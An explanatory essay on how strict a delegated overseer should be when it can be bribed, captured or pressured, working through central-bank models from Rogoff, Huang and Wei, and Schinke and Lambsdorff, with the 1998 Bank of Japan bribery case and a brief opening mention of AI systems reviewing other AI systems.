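# How strict should an overseer be when it can be bribed, captured or pressured?

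## Why appoint an overseer stricter than yourself

A party that would benefit from keeping a promise, but knows it will be unwilling to keep it when the time comes, can hand the decision to a stricter overseer. Governments do this with central banks, auditors, safety inspectors and bank supervisors, and AI developers now do something similar when they set one AI system to review the actions of another. The principal is the party that appoints the overseer. The overseer, or delegate, is the person, agency or AI system that receives the decision, and the overseen party is the one whose conduct the overseer judges or restrains. Strictness is how much more weight the overseer gives to preventing the harm it guards against than the principal does.

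Economists developed much of the theory for central banks, where they call strictness conservatism. The standard reference is a 1985 paper by Kenneth Rogoff, who assumes that the central banker is honest. Many real overseers, however, work within reach of people who would bribe, hire or threaten them. It is far from obvious whether a principal who fears this should appoint someone even stricter or someone more lenient.

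### The commitment problem

Suppose a lecturer announces that late essays will get no marks. Before the deadline, the announcement is useful because it makes students start early. Once the deadline has passed, a late essay is already written and a zero helps nobody, so the lecturer accepts it. Students who know their lecturer expect this and hand in late from the start. This happens even though nobody is weak-willed or badly informed, because the announcement can only do good before the deadline, while the lecturer has to honour it afterwards. Economists call this a commitment problem. A principal gains by promising restraint but would later gain by breaking the promise, so nobody believes it.

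The lecturer could pass all extension requests to a departmental office known for refusing them. Essays would then arrive on time. The drawback is that the office would also refuse the student who spent the week in hospital.

The economists Kydland and Prescott stated the problem in its general form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built, but where houses, once built, are worth protecting with dams and levees. Builders know this, so unless a law forbids it they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The background paper to their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), has a similar example with tropical storms. If the government could bind itself to give no help, nobody would settle in the storm's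 path, and it would never have to refuse any. In both cases the government shares its citizens' aims and understands the effects of its actions. It still does worse than it could, because it chooses the best action at each date instead of binding itself in advance.

Monetary policy has the same structure. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, real wages fall, firms hire more people and unemployment drops for a while. A government that has promised stable prices therefore has a reason to break its promise once wages are agreed. Wage setters understand this and build the extra inflation into their contracts, which cancels the surprise. Kydland and Prescott showed that the result is excessive inflation, with unemployment no lower than it would be under stable prices. The extra average inflation is called the inflation bias.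 The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that policymakers who care more about unemployment get more inflation and the same unemployment.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, compared outcomes in a small model where the harm from inflation grows with its square and the benefit of surprise inflation is proportional to its size. With both parameters set to 1, a policymaker who keeps a believed promise of zero inflation has a net loss of 0. Breaking that promise lowers the loss to −½ because the inflation is a surprise. A policymaker whom nobody believes inflates anyway, surprises no one, and has a loss of +½. Policymakers have a reason to surprise people besides reducing unemployment, because surprise inflation also reduces the real value of public debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt outstanding in 1981,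 and Barro and Gordon estimated that one percentage point of surprise inflation would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion, roughly what the government earned from creating money in a year.

In Barro and Gordon's model, fear for its reputation can hold a government to a promise of low inflation, but not zero inflation. If the government breaks its promise, the public disbelieves it for one period. For a promise of zero inflation, this punishment is as large as the gain from breaking the promise but arrives a period later, so it is too small to deter a government that discounts the future at all. The lowest rate a government can credibly promise depends on its patience. If it values next period's costs at 90% of this period's, that rate is about 5% of the rate under full discretion, and if it values them at 50%, the rate is a third. An impatient government, such as one with an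 election coming, therefore has more reason to look for outside help.

### Rogoff's central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed an appointment in place of a promise: put someone in charge of the central bank who minds inflation more than society does, and leave that person alone. A simplified version of the argument, close to the one that Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, use, needs two equations. Society's loss in any period is

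½[π² + b(y − k)²]

and output follows

y = π − πᵉ − s.

π is inflation, measured from the rate society likes best, so zero is ideal. y is output relative to its normal level, and k is how far above that level society would like output to be. k is positive because income taxes, unemployment benefits and similar distortions leave people working and producing less than would be best for everyone together. b is the importance of stable output relative to stable prices. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones, and the ½ only simplifies the algebra. In the second equation, πᵉ is the inflation wage setters expect, so inflation raises output only when it exceeds what they expected. s is a supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. It averages zero and has variance σ², and a positive s lowers output. Wage setters move first, then the shock arrives, then the banker sees it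 and picks π.

Now give the decision to a banker whose loss has the same form, with a weight d in place of b. A lower d means a stricter banker: d = b is society's own taste, and d = 0 is someone who cares about prices and nothing else. The banker takes πᵉ as given, and the choice that minimises the banker's loss is

π = d(πᵉ + s + k)/(1 + d).

Wage setters can work this out too. They do not know s, but they know that it averages zero, so their forecast has to satisfy πᵉ = d(πᵉ + k)/(1 + d). The only solution is πᵉ = dk. Putting that back in gives

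π = dk + ds/(1 + d)  and  y = −s/(1 + d).

Average inflation is dk, which is the inflation bias. At that rate, the banker would dislike a little more inflation exactly as much as they would like the extra output, so they have no reason to raise inflation further. Average output is zero whatever the value of d, so a stricter banker, with a lower d, reduces the bias without reducing average output. The drawback is that output absorbs more of each shock. When d = 1, each shock is split equally between inflation and output, but when d = 0, it falls entirely on output.

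Averaged over shocks and judged by society's own weight b, the loss is

½[d²k² + (d² + b)σ²/(1 + d)² + bk²],

and the d that makes it smallest solves

dk²(1 + d)³ = (b − d)σ².

The left side is zero at d = 0 and rises with d, while the right side falls to zero at d = b, so they cross once, strictly between 0 and b. A banker who shares society's weight on inflation already responds to shocks as society prefers. A slightly stricter banker would do almost no harm by distorting that response and would bring a real gain by lowering average inflation. If the banker instead never tolerates any inflation, a slightly more lenient one would be better, because a trace of average inflation does almost no harm and the relief from shocks is substantial. In Rogoff's words, the ideal banker places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

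Suppose b = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 4. The condition becomes d(1 + d)³ = 4(1 − d), which gives d ≈ 0.53.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Variance of inflation | Variance of output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight (d = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Best banker (d ≈ 0.53) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Banker who cares only about prices (d = 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.50 |
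| Ideal promise, if the public believed it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

The ideal promise is to keep average inflation at zero and still respond to shocks as society would wish. The best banker closes a little over half of the gap between the loss under that promise and the loss under a banker who shares society's own weight. (Every row includes a loss of 0.50 that no monetary policy can remove, because average output never reaches k.) The remaining gap may be smaller in a richer model. Martínez-Bruera (2026) found in a quantitative exercise that handing policy to a Rogoff-style banker comes close to the optimum when the public learns about the bank's commitment from its actions.

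### Why total strictness fails even with an honest banker

In the example, appointing a banker who cares only about prices leaves society worse off than not delegating, with a loss of 2.50 compared with 2.00. The banker is honest and competent and does the job as appointed. As in the case of the student in hospital, the harm comes from strictness in the wrong circumstances. A little inflation after an oil shock would keep people in work, but the banker always refuses to allow it.

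The best choice of banker depends on the size of the shocks. With b and k still at 1, the fanatic and no delegation do equally well when the shock variance is 2. At lower variances the fanatic does better than no delegation, though never better than the best intermediate banker. The best d rises from about 0.31 when σ² is 1 to about 0.75 when it is 16. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts derive the more general result that larger shocks call for a banker closer to society's own preferences. A larger k, or a society that cares more about employment, calls for a banker further from those preferences, since both raise the inflation bias. Data for nineteen industrial countries gave these results weak support, as only one of their four determinants, the strength of the link between surprise inflation and unemployment, was statistically significant.

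At d = 0.53, the banker gives inflation about 1.9 times the relative weight that society does. *Conservative Central Banks*, by Hughes Hallett and Proske, uses Rogoff's model and concludes that a banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, and less than that in countries whose output swings more widely. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the parameters in the example are arbitrary.

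Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* concludes that a central bank can be too independent, measuring independence by the weight the bank puts on inflation. Its main example is the German Bundesbank, then the world's most admired strict central bank. In the disinflation of 1981 to 1986, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation. The United States lost about 1.8% in its disinflation of 1980 to 1984. The comparison is loose, because wages and prices may respond differently in the two countries, but it counts against the idea that a strict bank's reputation lets it lower inflation with little lost output.

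A rigid rule has the same defect as a fanatical banker. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, observes that this would have been a mistake, because changes in payment systems that Friedman did not foresee later made the demand for money very unstable. Some economists have instead proposed an escape clause that suspends the rule when a shock is large enough, or letting the government overrule the banker at some loss to itself. Rogoff thinks central banks were too slow to use such an escape clause in 2008 and that this made the recession deeper and longer.

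### Rival remedies

Contracts and inflation targets are alternatives to a strict banker. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a contract tying the banker's rewards to actual inflation can remove the bias and keep the right response to shocks. In the notation above, a banker with society's own weight b who also loses bk for every unit of inflation will produce zero inflation on average, and the loss falls to 1.50, as under the ideal promise. Chortareas and Miller (2000), in *Optimal Central Banker Contracts and Common Agency*, compare the penalty to a corrective tax, like one on pollution. An inflation target can have the same effect. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, would set the target below the best rate by the amount of the bias. In the example, the target would be −1, and the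 banker would overshoot it by 1 and produce zero inflation. Svensson concluded that this beats Rogoff's banker outright, at least where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. Where it does persist, a fixed target or contract removes only the average bias, and one of Svensson's solutions combines a strict banker with a target that varies with the state of the economy.

Herrendorf and Lockwood (1996), in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, defend the strict banker against both alternatives. They suppose that wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign. The part wage setters foresee then works like a change in k, raising expected inflation and doing nothing for output. The bias therefore varies from period to period, and a fixed penalty or target can cancel only its average, while a lower d shrinks it in every period. In the published version,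 Herrendorf and Lockwood say that strictness is desirable if the government cannot write a contract or target that adjusts to every circumstance. This is a mild condition, since few governments can. Another weakness of Walsh's contract is that it works only on a banker who responds to rewards, and as Chortareas and Miller point out, such a banker may respond to other people's rewards too.

### Bribery, capture and pressure

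All of this assumes that the appointment stands and that the banker acts on their own preferences. Rogoff recalls that referees of the 1985 paper doubted the first assumption, objecting that the government could take away a central bank's independence whenever convenient. Rogoff replies that independence puts obstacles in the government's way, and that enough of them may be all a country needs. Rogoff counts the worldwide fall in inflation after central banks gained independence as strong evidence for this.

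People with a stake in the outcome can also leave the institution in place and try to influence the overseer. Bribery is paying the overseer for a particular decision. Capture is a lasting bias towards the overseen party, which can come from career prospects, a shared outlook, dependence or repeated favours. Pressure is the use of threats, public attacks or other harm to change the overseer's decisions.

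A bribe is a payment for a particular decision, and its influence should end when the payments stop. Capture needs no such exchange. Chortareas and Miller cite the view of other economists that central bankers consider how their decisions will affect their standing and later careers, and that what the private sector can promise may outweigh their public salaries. Such promises are informal and unenforceable in court. A bank chairman who hints at a directorship just before a vote is close to offering a bribe. It is capture when officials simply know that most of their predecessors went on to well-paid jobs in banking, and nobody ever mentions it. Pressure differs from both because it punishes the overseer for resisting instead of rewarding it for complying. Rogoff gives the example of President Trump and his advisers, who routinely attacked the US Federal Reserve for keeping interest rates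 too high.

Any of the three can open a gap between the overseer's own preferences and its conduct. A banker chosen for a d of 0.53 may set policy as though d were 0.8, and 0.8 is then the effective weight, the one that the banker's decisions reveal once outside influence has been added to personal taste. Wage setters will base their forecasts on the effective weight if they can see it. But influence on the overseer is only one of the ways in which corruption can upset Rogoff's calculation. It can enter at four points:

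1. The surroundings of the overseer. The overseer is honest, but officials elsewhere in the state steal tax revenue or sell favours, and this changes the costs and temptations that the overseer has to balance.
2. The overseer's private profit from its own decisions. A central banker whose property gains value with inflation, or an inspector who keeps a share of the fines, needs nobody to offer a bribe.
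3. Payments or threats from outside parties, who make them depend on what the overseer decides.
4. The enforcement of the overseer's rulings. The overseer sets a strict standard and means it, but the officials who apply it take money to look away.

Corruption can move the best degree of strictness in either direction, and which direction depends on the point at which it enters.

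## Models of central banks in corrupt states

A government can pay for roads and schools by taxing people or by printing money. Economists call the government's gain from printing money seigniorage. Printing money causes inflation, which works like a tax on everyone who holds cash. Where tax officials steal much of what they collect, seigniorage may be one of the few dependable revenues left. A very strict central banker then keeps prices stable but leaves the government less money for public services.

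That argument concerns an honest banker in a corrupt state, where corruption gives society a reason to want some inflation. Another concerns a banker who is personally corrupt and sells advance news of the bank's decisions, and this corruption changes what the banker wants. People often confuse the two arguments because both start from Rogoff's strict banker and add corruption.

### An honest banker and corrupt tax collectors

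Huang and Wei (2006), in *Monetary policies for developing countries*, worked out how strict a banker should be when part of the tax revenue disappears on its way to the treasury. Collectors may steal it outright, or take a bribe to let a firm pay less. Society's loss is

½[π² + by² + c(g − G)²].

As in Rogoff's model, π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level and b is the weight on output. Public spending as a share of national output is g, the share society wants is G, and c is the importance of reaching it. Output follows

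y = α(π − πᵉ) − βτ,

where τ is the tax rate, α measures how strongly surprise inflation raises output, and β how strongly taxes lower it. The government's budget is

g = φτ + π.

φ is the share of each unit of tax that reaches the government, so φ = 1 means that nothing leaks and φ = 0 that everything does. The π in the budget is seigniorage, and none of it leaks. Huang and Wei (2003), in the working paper *Monetary Policies for Developing Countries*, justify this by pointing out that taxes pass through many more layers of officials. Seigniorage can be a large sum. Between 1971 and 1982, according to figures that Huang and Wei cite, it made up 13.1% of government revenue in India, 21.6% in Bolivia and 28.0% in Ghana.

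Society in this model wants output at its normal level and no higher, so Rogoff's source of inflation bias is absent. The bias comes instead from taxes, which push output below normal. A banker who takes the public's expectations as given would like to push output back up with some surprise inflation, but the public expects this, so the inflation doesn't raise output.

The banker therefore has two reasons to inflate. The first is revenue, since a little more inflation pays for public spending that society values at c(G − g). Society would want this inflation even if the banker could make a believable promise. The second is the temptation to surprise people with inflation, which has a strength of bαβτ and does society no good. The tax authority helps determine the relative size of the two motives. It raises the tax rate until the harm from a little more tax, bβ²τ, equals the value of the revenue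 that actually arrives, φc(G − g). The temptation is therefore (α/β)φ times as large as the revenue motive.

Now give the banker a weight S on inflation, where society's own weight is 1. The banker chooses inflation so that

Sπ = c(G − g)[1 + (α/β)φ].

A banker bound by a believed promise would choose π = c(G − g). The two coincide when

S* = 1 + (α/β)φ.

The extra weight on inflation exactly cancels the temptation without changing the revenue motive, so this banker produces the same outcome as a believed promise. If surprise inflation and taxes affect output equally (α = β), the formula becomes S* = 1 + φ. In the table, α, β, b, c and G all equal 1.

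| Share of tax that arrives (φ) | Best weight on inflation (S*) | Inflation, best banker | Inflation, banker with society's weight | Tax rate, best banker | Society's loss, best banker | Society's loss, banker with society's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.222 | 0.231 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

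If tax collectors are honest, the central banker should give inflation twice the weight that society does. If corruption takes half the revenue, the best weight is one and a half times society's, and if it takes all the revenue, the two weights should be equal. In that last case a tax would depress output and raise no money, so the government levies none. Output is then at its normal level, so nobody is tempted to raise it with surprise inflation and a strict banker isn't needed to counter that temptation. Inflation is high only because the state has no income besides printing money.

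When a central banker gives inflation the same weight as society does, inflation first rises with corruption and then falls. Huang and Wei show that this pattern holds generally for central bankers who cannot commit to a policy. As corruption drains more tax revenue, the government needs more seigniorage, but it also taxes less, which weakens the temptation to inflate. A country's inflation rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its tax collectors steal.

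A mistake about φ does limited damage when leakage is moderate. If half the revenue leaks and the government hires the banker suited to honest tax collectors (S = 2), the loss is 0.227, compared with the lowest achievable loss of 0.222 and 0.231 under a banker with society's own weight. Once about three-fifths of the revenue leaks, the overly strict banker becomes worse than the one with society's weight. If all the revenue leaks, the loss is 0.278 under the strict banker and 0.250 under the other.

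Rogoff's best banker closes only part of the gap between discretion and a believed promise, while Huang and Wei's closes all of it, mainly because their model has no shocks for a strict banker to handle badly. With shocks, the best S would presumably lie between society's weight and Huang and Wei's formula. Their model also leaves out public debt. A government that can borrow needs less seigniorage this year, but it also gains from inflating its debts away, so the direction of the error is unclear. The model also assumes that the banker takes no bribes, so the result can't be used to choose a banker when the central bank itself is corrupt.

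The reason for moderation holds despite these gaps. Strictness has a cost that Rogoff's model omits. Huang and Wei's 2001 draft, *Corruption and Monetary Policy*, describes it as the additional cost of higher taxes, because the government must raise taxes or cut public services to replace every unit of seigniorage that the banker refuses.

### Importing another country's strictness

Economists often advise governments that lack credibility to borrow it from abroad. A country can fix its exchange rate to a low-inflation currency, or adopt a currency board, which backs all the money it issues with foreign reserves. It can also replace its own currency with the dollar. All three import the inflation rate of a country that probably collects taxes more effectively.

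Huang and Wei compare Sweden and Russia in a deliberately artificial example. They suppose that the two countries differ only in corruption, with φ = 1 in Sweden and φ = ¼ in Russia, and set α at ¼. Russia's best inflation target is then six times Sweden's, so if 3% suits Sweden, 18% suits Russia. The 18% is not a recommendation, because the ratio depends heavily on the numbers chosen, but the example shows that leakage can have a large effect on the best target.

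A country that pegs its currency to a cleaner country's ends up with too little inflation and taxes that are too high. Its government always has a reason to abandon the peg, and investors know this, so the peg may have little credibility. Adopting the dollar is harder to reverse, but the country gives up all its seigniorage. Huang and Wei therefore rank an inflation target suited to the country's own institutions above a copied target of 1–4%. They rank the copied target at least as high as a peg or a currency board, and the dollar below all of these. An optimally strict central banker does as well as the well-chosen target and may be easier to install.

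People who expect rapid inflation stop holding the currency, so beyond some rate further inflation brings the government less revenue. Huang and Wei include this effect and find that, where the government can commit itself, the best inflation rate never exceeds the rate at which revenue begins to fall. Below that limit, more leakage still raises the best inflation rate.

### Does low inflation force governments to reform?

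Huang and Wei doubt that cutting off seigniorage would force a government to clean up its tax office, as a lender such as the International Monetary Fund might hope. In their model, reform places a burden on the government, which may be the rents its officials give up or the resistance of people who profit from leaked taxes. The government chooses an effort f of at least 1, and the burden is proportional to f − 1. This effort raises the share of taxes that reaches the treasury from φ₀ to φ₀√f. Stopping the leak completely therefore takes f = 4 in a country where half of taxes initially reach the treasury, and f = 100 where only a tenth do.

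Where institutions are very poor, even great effort brings in little money, so the government makes no effort. Huang and Wei call this a poor-institution trap and suggest that reform should perhaps come before a low-inflation regime. Where institutions are only moderately weak and reform is easy enough, the government would choose to reform anyway, and a low inflation target would do no harm.

The trap depends on how the model measures effort, and Huang and Wei concede that a different assumption could change it. In the 2003 version, effort adds to φ instead of multiplying it. A small first step from φ = 0 then barely lowers the loss, but a complete clean-up lowers it from 0.250 to 0.167 in the table, which a government might well find worth the effort.

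The calculation also does not fully support the conclusion, because Huang and Wei work out the incentive to reform for a government with the inflation rate that suits it. If outsiders instead hold inflation at zero, taxes become the only source of revenue. In the same numerical example, a complete clean-up then lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.25, three times the previous gain. Pressure of this kind therefore strengthens the case for reform. But it also doubles the loss of a country that fails to reform, from 0.25 to 0.50, and the countries deepest in the trap are the most likely to fail.

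### The Bank of Japan scandal

On 11 March 1998, Japanese prosecutors raided the Bank of Japan and arrested Yasuyuki Yoshizawa, the head of its capital markets division. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank of Japan Exec Arrested in Deepening Scandal* called the raid unprecedented. Business Standard's *Bank Of Japan Official Arrested On Corruption Charges* noted that a new law giving the bank more independence from the finance ministry was to take effect three weeks after the raid.

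Prosecutors accused Yoshizawa of accepting meals and golf outings from the Industrial Bank of Japan and Sanwa Bank in exchange for information about the central bank's money-market operations. Over about four years, the entertainment was worth 4.3 million yen, or about $33,000 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan's Financial Scandal Reaches to New Heights*. Yoshizawa's office set short-term interest rates, and he had early access to the central bank's survey of business confidence, which moves financial markets.

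Other Bank of Japan officials had also accepted entertainment from banks. The Japan Times' *Banks wining dining of BOJ officials said not uncommon* (1998) cited sources who said that each bank entertained officials below the level of governor and vice governor at least four times a year, at about 100,000 yen a head, and that Yoshizawa's superiors had come along too. The governor, Yasuo Matsushita, offered to resign, according to The Japan Times' *Matsushita offers to quit for BOJ bribery scandal* (1998). The Independent's *Japan Bank punishes 98 over scandal* reported that the bank disciplined 98 staff after a two-month internal investigation. The Financial Supervisory Agency's *Administrative actions against financial institutions involved in recent bribery cases* (1998) records that prosecutors named senior managers and staff of ten banks in that year's wider bribery cases, which also involved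 officials of other financial authorities.

In *Insider Trading among Central Bankers* (2006), the economists Michael Schinke and Johann Graf Lambsdorff took the case as the starting point for a theory of central bankers who sell information. They add that Japan's 146 largest banks employed about 230 people to manage relations with the central bank. They also describe a punishment that insiders called "yakitori", or grilled chicken, in which the central bank withheld funds from a bank that had displeased it. In 1991 the Bank of Japan allegedly withdrew 100 billion yen overnight from Tokai Bank, which had dismissed a vice-president who came from the central bank.

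Some details in their account need correcting. They date the arrest to 13 March and value the entertainment at €51,600, well above the figure reported in the press at the time. They also state as fact that Yoshizawa leaked secrets, but he pleaded guilty in June 1998 only to taking the bribes and denied leaking vital information in return, according to The Japan Times' *BOJ official admits taking bribes denies leaking bank info* (1998).

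The case shows that commercial banks paid for access to officials who held valuable information. The model depends on officials changing monetary policy in order to have more to sell, but these reports include no claim that anyone did this. The Tokai story comes closer, since the bank allegedly used its control of money for its own ends, but the motive was revenge.

### A banker with news to sell

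In Schinke and Lambsdorff's model, the corrupt banker both decides the money supply and sells advance word of the decision. If the money supply stays constant, the banker has nothing to sell. Any change is worth money to a bank that hears of it first, whether the change is up or down, and larger changes are worth more. The banker minimises

π² + λ(y − k)² − κγ²m².

The first two terms are those of Rogoff's model, with λ as the banker's weight on output and k as the distance by which desired output exceeds the normal level. The last term is the income from selling news. Money growth is m, which equals π + y because people need more money when prices or incomes rise. The amount of money that people hold relative to their income is γ. The banker's corruptibility is κ, which is zero for someone who makes nothing from inside knowledge and close to one for someone who pockets its full value. Output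 follows

y = (π − πᵉ − s)/θ,

where s is again the supply shock, and θ measures how much inflation rises when output exceeds its normal level.

Bribe income grows with the square of m. Schinke and Lambsdorff justify this by arguing that the risk of exposure rises with the number of deals and people involved, but not clearly with the size of a deal. A corrupt official therefore gains more from one large secret deal than from several small ones.

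Consider an ordinary year without a shock. An honest banker who would like output above normal already produces some inflation on average, so the money supply is growing and there is news of growth to sell. A corrupt banker can make the news more valuable by letting money grow faster still. Wage setters expect this and build it into their contracts. Average inflation becomes

πᵉ = λk/[θ − κγ²(1 + θ)],

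which rises with κ. Bribery here multiplies an inflation bias that already exists. If k were zero it would create none, since news of a contraction sells as well as news of an expansion.

In *Non-benevolent central banks*, Lambsdorff and Schinke (2002) had earlier studied a banker who could profit only by expanding the money supply. Corruption then adds directly to inflation, because the public distrusts the banker's motives as well as promises. Lambsdorff and Schinke argue that this distrust can help, since high expected inflation may force a conservative banker to hold actual inflation down. They also warn that independence fails if it protects the banker from politicians but also gives the banker room for corrupt deals.

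Now let an oil shock hit. Inflation departs from its expected rate by

π − πᵉ = s[λ − κγ²(1 + θ)]/[θ² + λ − κγ²(1 + θ)²].

An honest banker has κ = 0. The expression is then positive unless the banker cares only about prices, in which case it is zero. When it is positive, the banker accepts some extra inflation to soften the slump. As κ rises, the numerator shrinks and then turns negative, at which point the banker lowers inflation during the slump and makes the slump worse.

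This happens only if λ is less than θ, which is how Schinke and Lambsdorff define a conservative banker. Their definition compares the banker's taste with a feature of the economy, so a conservative need not be stricter than society. An honest conservative lets money growth fall somewhat after an oil shock. News of the fall is valuable, and a corrupt conservative can make it more valuable by cutting money growth further. The further cut brings unemployment, but this banker does not mind unemployment much and likes the lower inflation. A banker with λ above θ, whom they call a populist, raises money growth after the same shock. The prospect of bribes leads a populist to raise it further, which causes more inflation but a milder slump.

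When λ = 1, θ = 2 and γ = 1, the response of inflation to the shock simplifies to (1 − 3κ)/(5 − 9κ).

| Corruptibility (κ) | Average inflation, as a multiple of k | Change in inflation after a shock of 1 | Change in output after a shock of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | +0.13 | −0.44 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.14 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

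At κ = 1/3 the banker does nothing about the shock, and output falls by 0.5. Above that value the banker amplifies the shock. At κ = 5/9 the denominator reaches zero and the model breaks down. From there on, bribe income grows faster than the harm from inflation, and the banker would choose limitless inflation or limitless deflation. This result depends heavily on the bribe being squared. If bribe income rose only in proportion to the change in money, the squared harm from inflation would eventually outweigh it, and the banker would choose a finite amount of inflation or deflation. The model comes from Schinke's (2005) dissertation, *Corruption and Central Banks*, which considered basing bribes on the absolute size of the change but preferred the square because its results were easier to interpret.

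A central banker who tightens policy in a slump looks principled. Schinke and Lambsdorff imagine a former populist who claims to have come round to stable prices but really wants a contraction to sell. Anyone who judged this banker only by the response to the shock would mistake corruption for strictness. At κ = 0.2, for example, the banker responds exactly as an honest one with λ of about 0.57 would.

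An observer can tell the two bankers apart by average inflation, which would be 0.29k under the honest banker with λ = 0.57 and is 0.71k under the corrupt one. When κ exceeds 1/3, the response to an oil shock is enough to identify the corrupt banker, who pushes inflation below its usual rate. Even an honest banker who cared only about prices would hold it steady. Real data are much noisier, but high average inflation together with strict policy in slumps ought to arouse suspicion.

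Schinke and Lambsdorff point out that a central banker who craves public attention has similar incentives to one who wants money, since nobody notices a bank that keeps the money supply steady.

### When a little corruption seems to help

Schinke and Lambsdorff give two numerical examples in which some corruption lowers society's expected loss. In the first, θ = 2 and society cares only about inflation, but the banker has λ = 1. Raising κ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.04 to 0.016. In the second, θ = 1, and society puts a weight of 2 on output while the banker puts a weight of 1.2 on it. The same rise in κ lowers the loss from 0.71 to 0.69.

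Bribery makes a conservative banker respond more harshly to shocks and a populist one respond more softly. This can help society only if the banker's taste lies between society's and θ, so that society is more conservative than its conservative banker or more populist than its populist one. In one example, society wants shocks to leave inflation untouched and its banker is too soft, so bribes help by hardening the banker's response. In another, bribes make a populist banker more generous, which suits a society that is even more populist.

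In the first example, the loss falls to zero at κ = 1/3, where inflation no longer reacts to shocks, and then rises again. When κ is above about 0.42, the corrupt banker is worse than the honest one.

An honest banker who shared society's tastes would do better in both examples, with a loss of zero in the first and 0.67 in the second. Corruption only makes up for a bad appointment, and Schinke and Lambsdorff say they are not defending it. They worry that a society with an unrepresentative banker may come to tolerate bribery because it likes the results. They therefore advise appointing bankers whose tastes match society's, and Schinke's dissertation gives the same advice.

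### Matching tastes compared with Rogoff's advice

Rogoff recommended the opposite, a banker stricter than society. The two recommendations differ partly because Schinke and Lambsdorff's examples contain no inflation bias. Both examples set desired output equal to normal output (k = 0 in the notation used here). A strict banker therefore has no bias to correct, and an honest banker who shares society's preferences is bound to be best.

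Even a small bias removes the apparent benefit of corruption. In the second example, raising κ from 0 to 0.2 raises average inflation from 1.2k to 2k. If the typical shock has a size of 1, the harm from this extra inflation outweighs the gain in handling shocks once k exceeds about 0.08. In the first example, the threshold is about 0.31.

A fairer test is to put a corruptible banker into the example used for Rogoff's model, where society's weight on output is 1, k = 1 and the shock variance is 4. Setting θ and γ to 1 makes the two models identical when κ = 0.

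| Corruptibility (κ) | Loss, banker with society's taste (λ = 1) | Best λ | Loss, best banker | Loss, banker who cares only about prices (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.56 | 1.89 | 4.28 |
| 0.2 | 2.89 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 26.50 |

Rogoff's advice holds up better. At each level of corruptibility in the table the best banker is still a good deal stricter than society, and matching society's taste costs more as κ rises, because bribery multiplies the inflation bias and a strict banker starts with less of it. But the best banker becomes slightly more lenient, since a strict banker's response to shocks is the one that bribery distorts most. The banker who cares only about prices, already a poor choice when honest, becomes a disaster. At κ = 0.2 this banker cuts inflation by 2 for each unit of shock and output falls by 3. (The loss of 26.50 is so large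 partly because the model breaks down for this banker at κ = 0.25.)

Schinke and Lambsdorff's worry about tolerance of corruption does not apply to the best bankers in this table either. Society's weight equals θ here, so a stricter banker's weight does not lie between society's weight and θ. Bribery therefore makes policy worse in every respect, and the public has no reason to tolerate it. The worry does apply when a populist society appoints a banker only a little less populist than itself. Schinke and Lambsdorff recognise in a footnote that such a society could also avoid the problem by choosing a truly conservative banker, with λ no greater than θ. They add that tolerance of corruption is likely to grow even more where bribery distorts policy in a direction the public likes, but they leave this outside their model.

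In this example the choice of banker matters much less than the banker's honesty. If κ is 0.2 and society has appointed the banker who would be best if honest, with λ = 0.53, the loss is 2.30. Replacing this banker with the best one for that level of corruptibility, at λ = 0.61, lowers the loss to 2.25. Halving κ instead, and then choosing the best banker, lowers it to 1.89. Schinke suggests that one way to reduce κ is to make central banks more open, so that a corrupt banker is more likely to be caught.

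## Models in which outsiders pay or press the overseer

The corrupt banker in Schinke and Lambsdorff's model sells news to buyers who want to hear it first, whatever it is. Most people who try to influence an overseer, however, want a particular decision. Exporters want lower interest rates, and companies that have agreed to merge want the competition authority's approval. Several such outsiders may try to influence the same overseer at once.

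### Several payers and one decision-maker

Economists call this situation common agency. Bernheim and Whinston worked out the theory in 1986, and Chortareas and Miller apply it to central banks. Sometimes the payers choose the agent, as when several countries set up a joint central bank. More often the agent already has the power to decide, and the people affected by its decisions try to influence it.

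In these models a lobby does not offer one bribe for one decision. It offers a price list, with a payment for every decision the overseer might take. Suppose a lobby promises a central banker a payment that shrinks by 1 whenever the lobby's own loss grows by 1. Steeper terms would make the lobby pay more for a change in policy than the change is worth to it, and flatter terms would leave worthwhile changes unbought. The banker wants a small loss and a large payment, and so minimises the sum of two losses:

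½[π² + d(y − k)²] + ½[π² + B(y − k)²].

Here d is again the banker's weight on output, and B is the lobby's. The sum is twice the loss of one banker whose weight is (d + B)/2. A banker with a weight of 0.5 who takes money from a lobby with a weight of 2 therefore behaves like an honest banker with a weight of 1.25.

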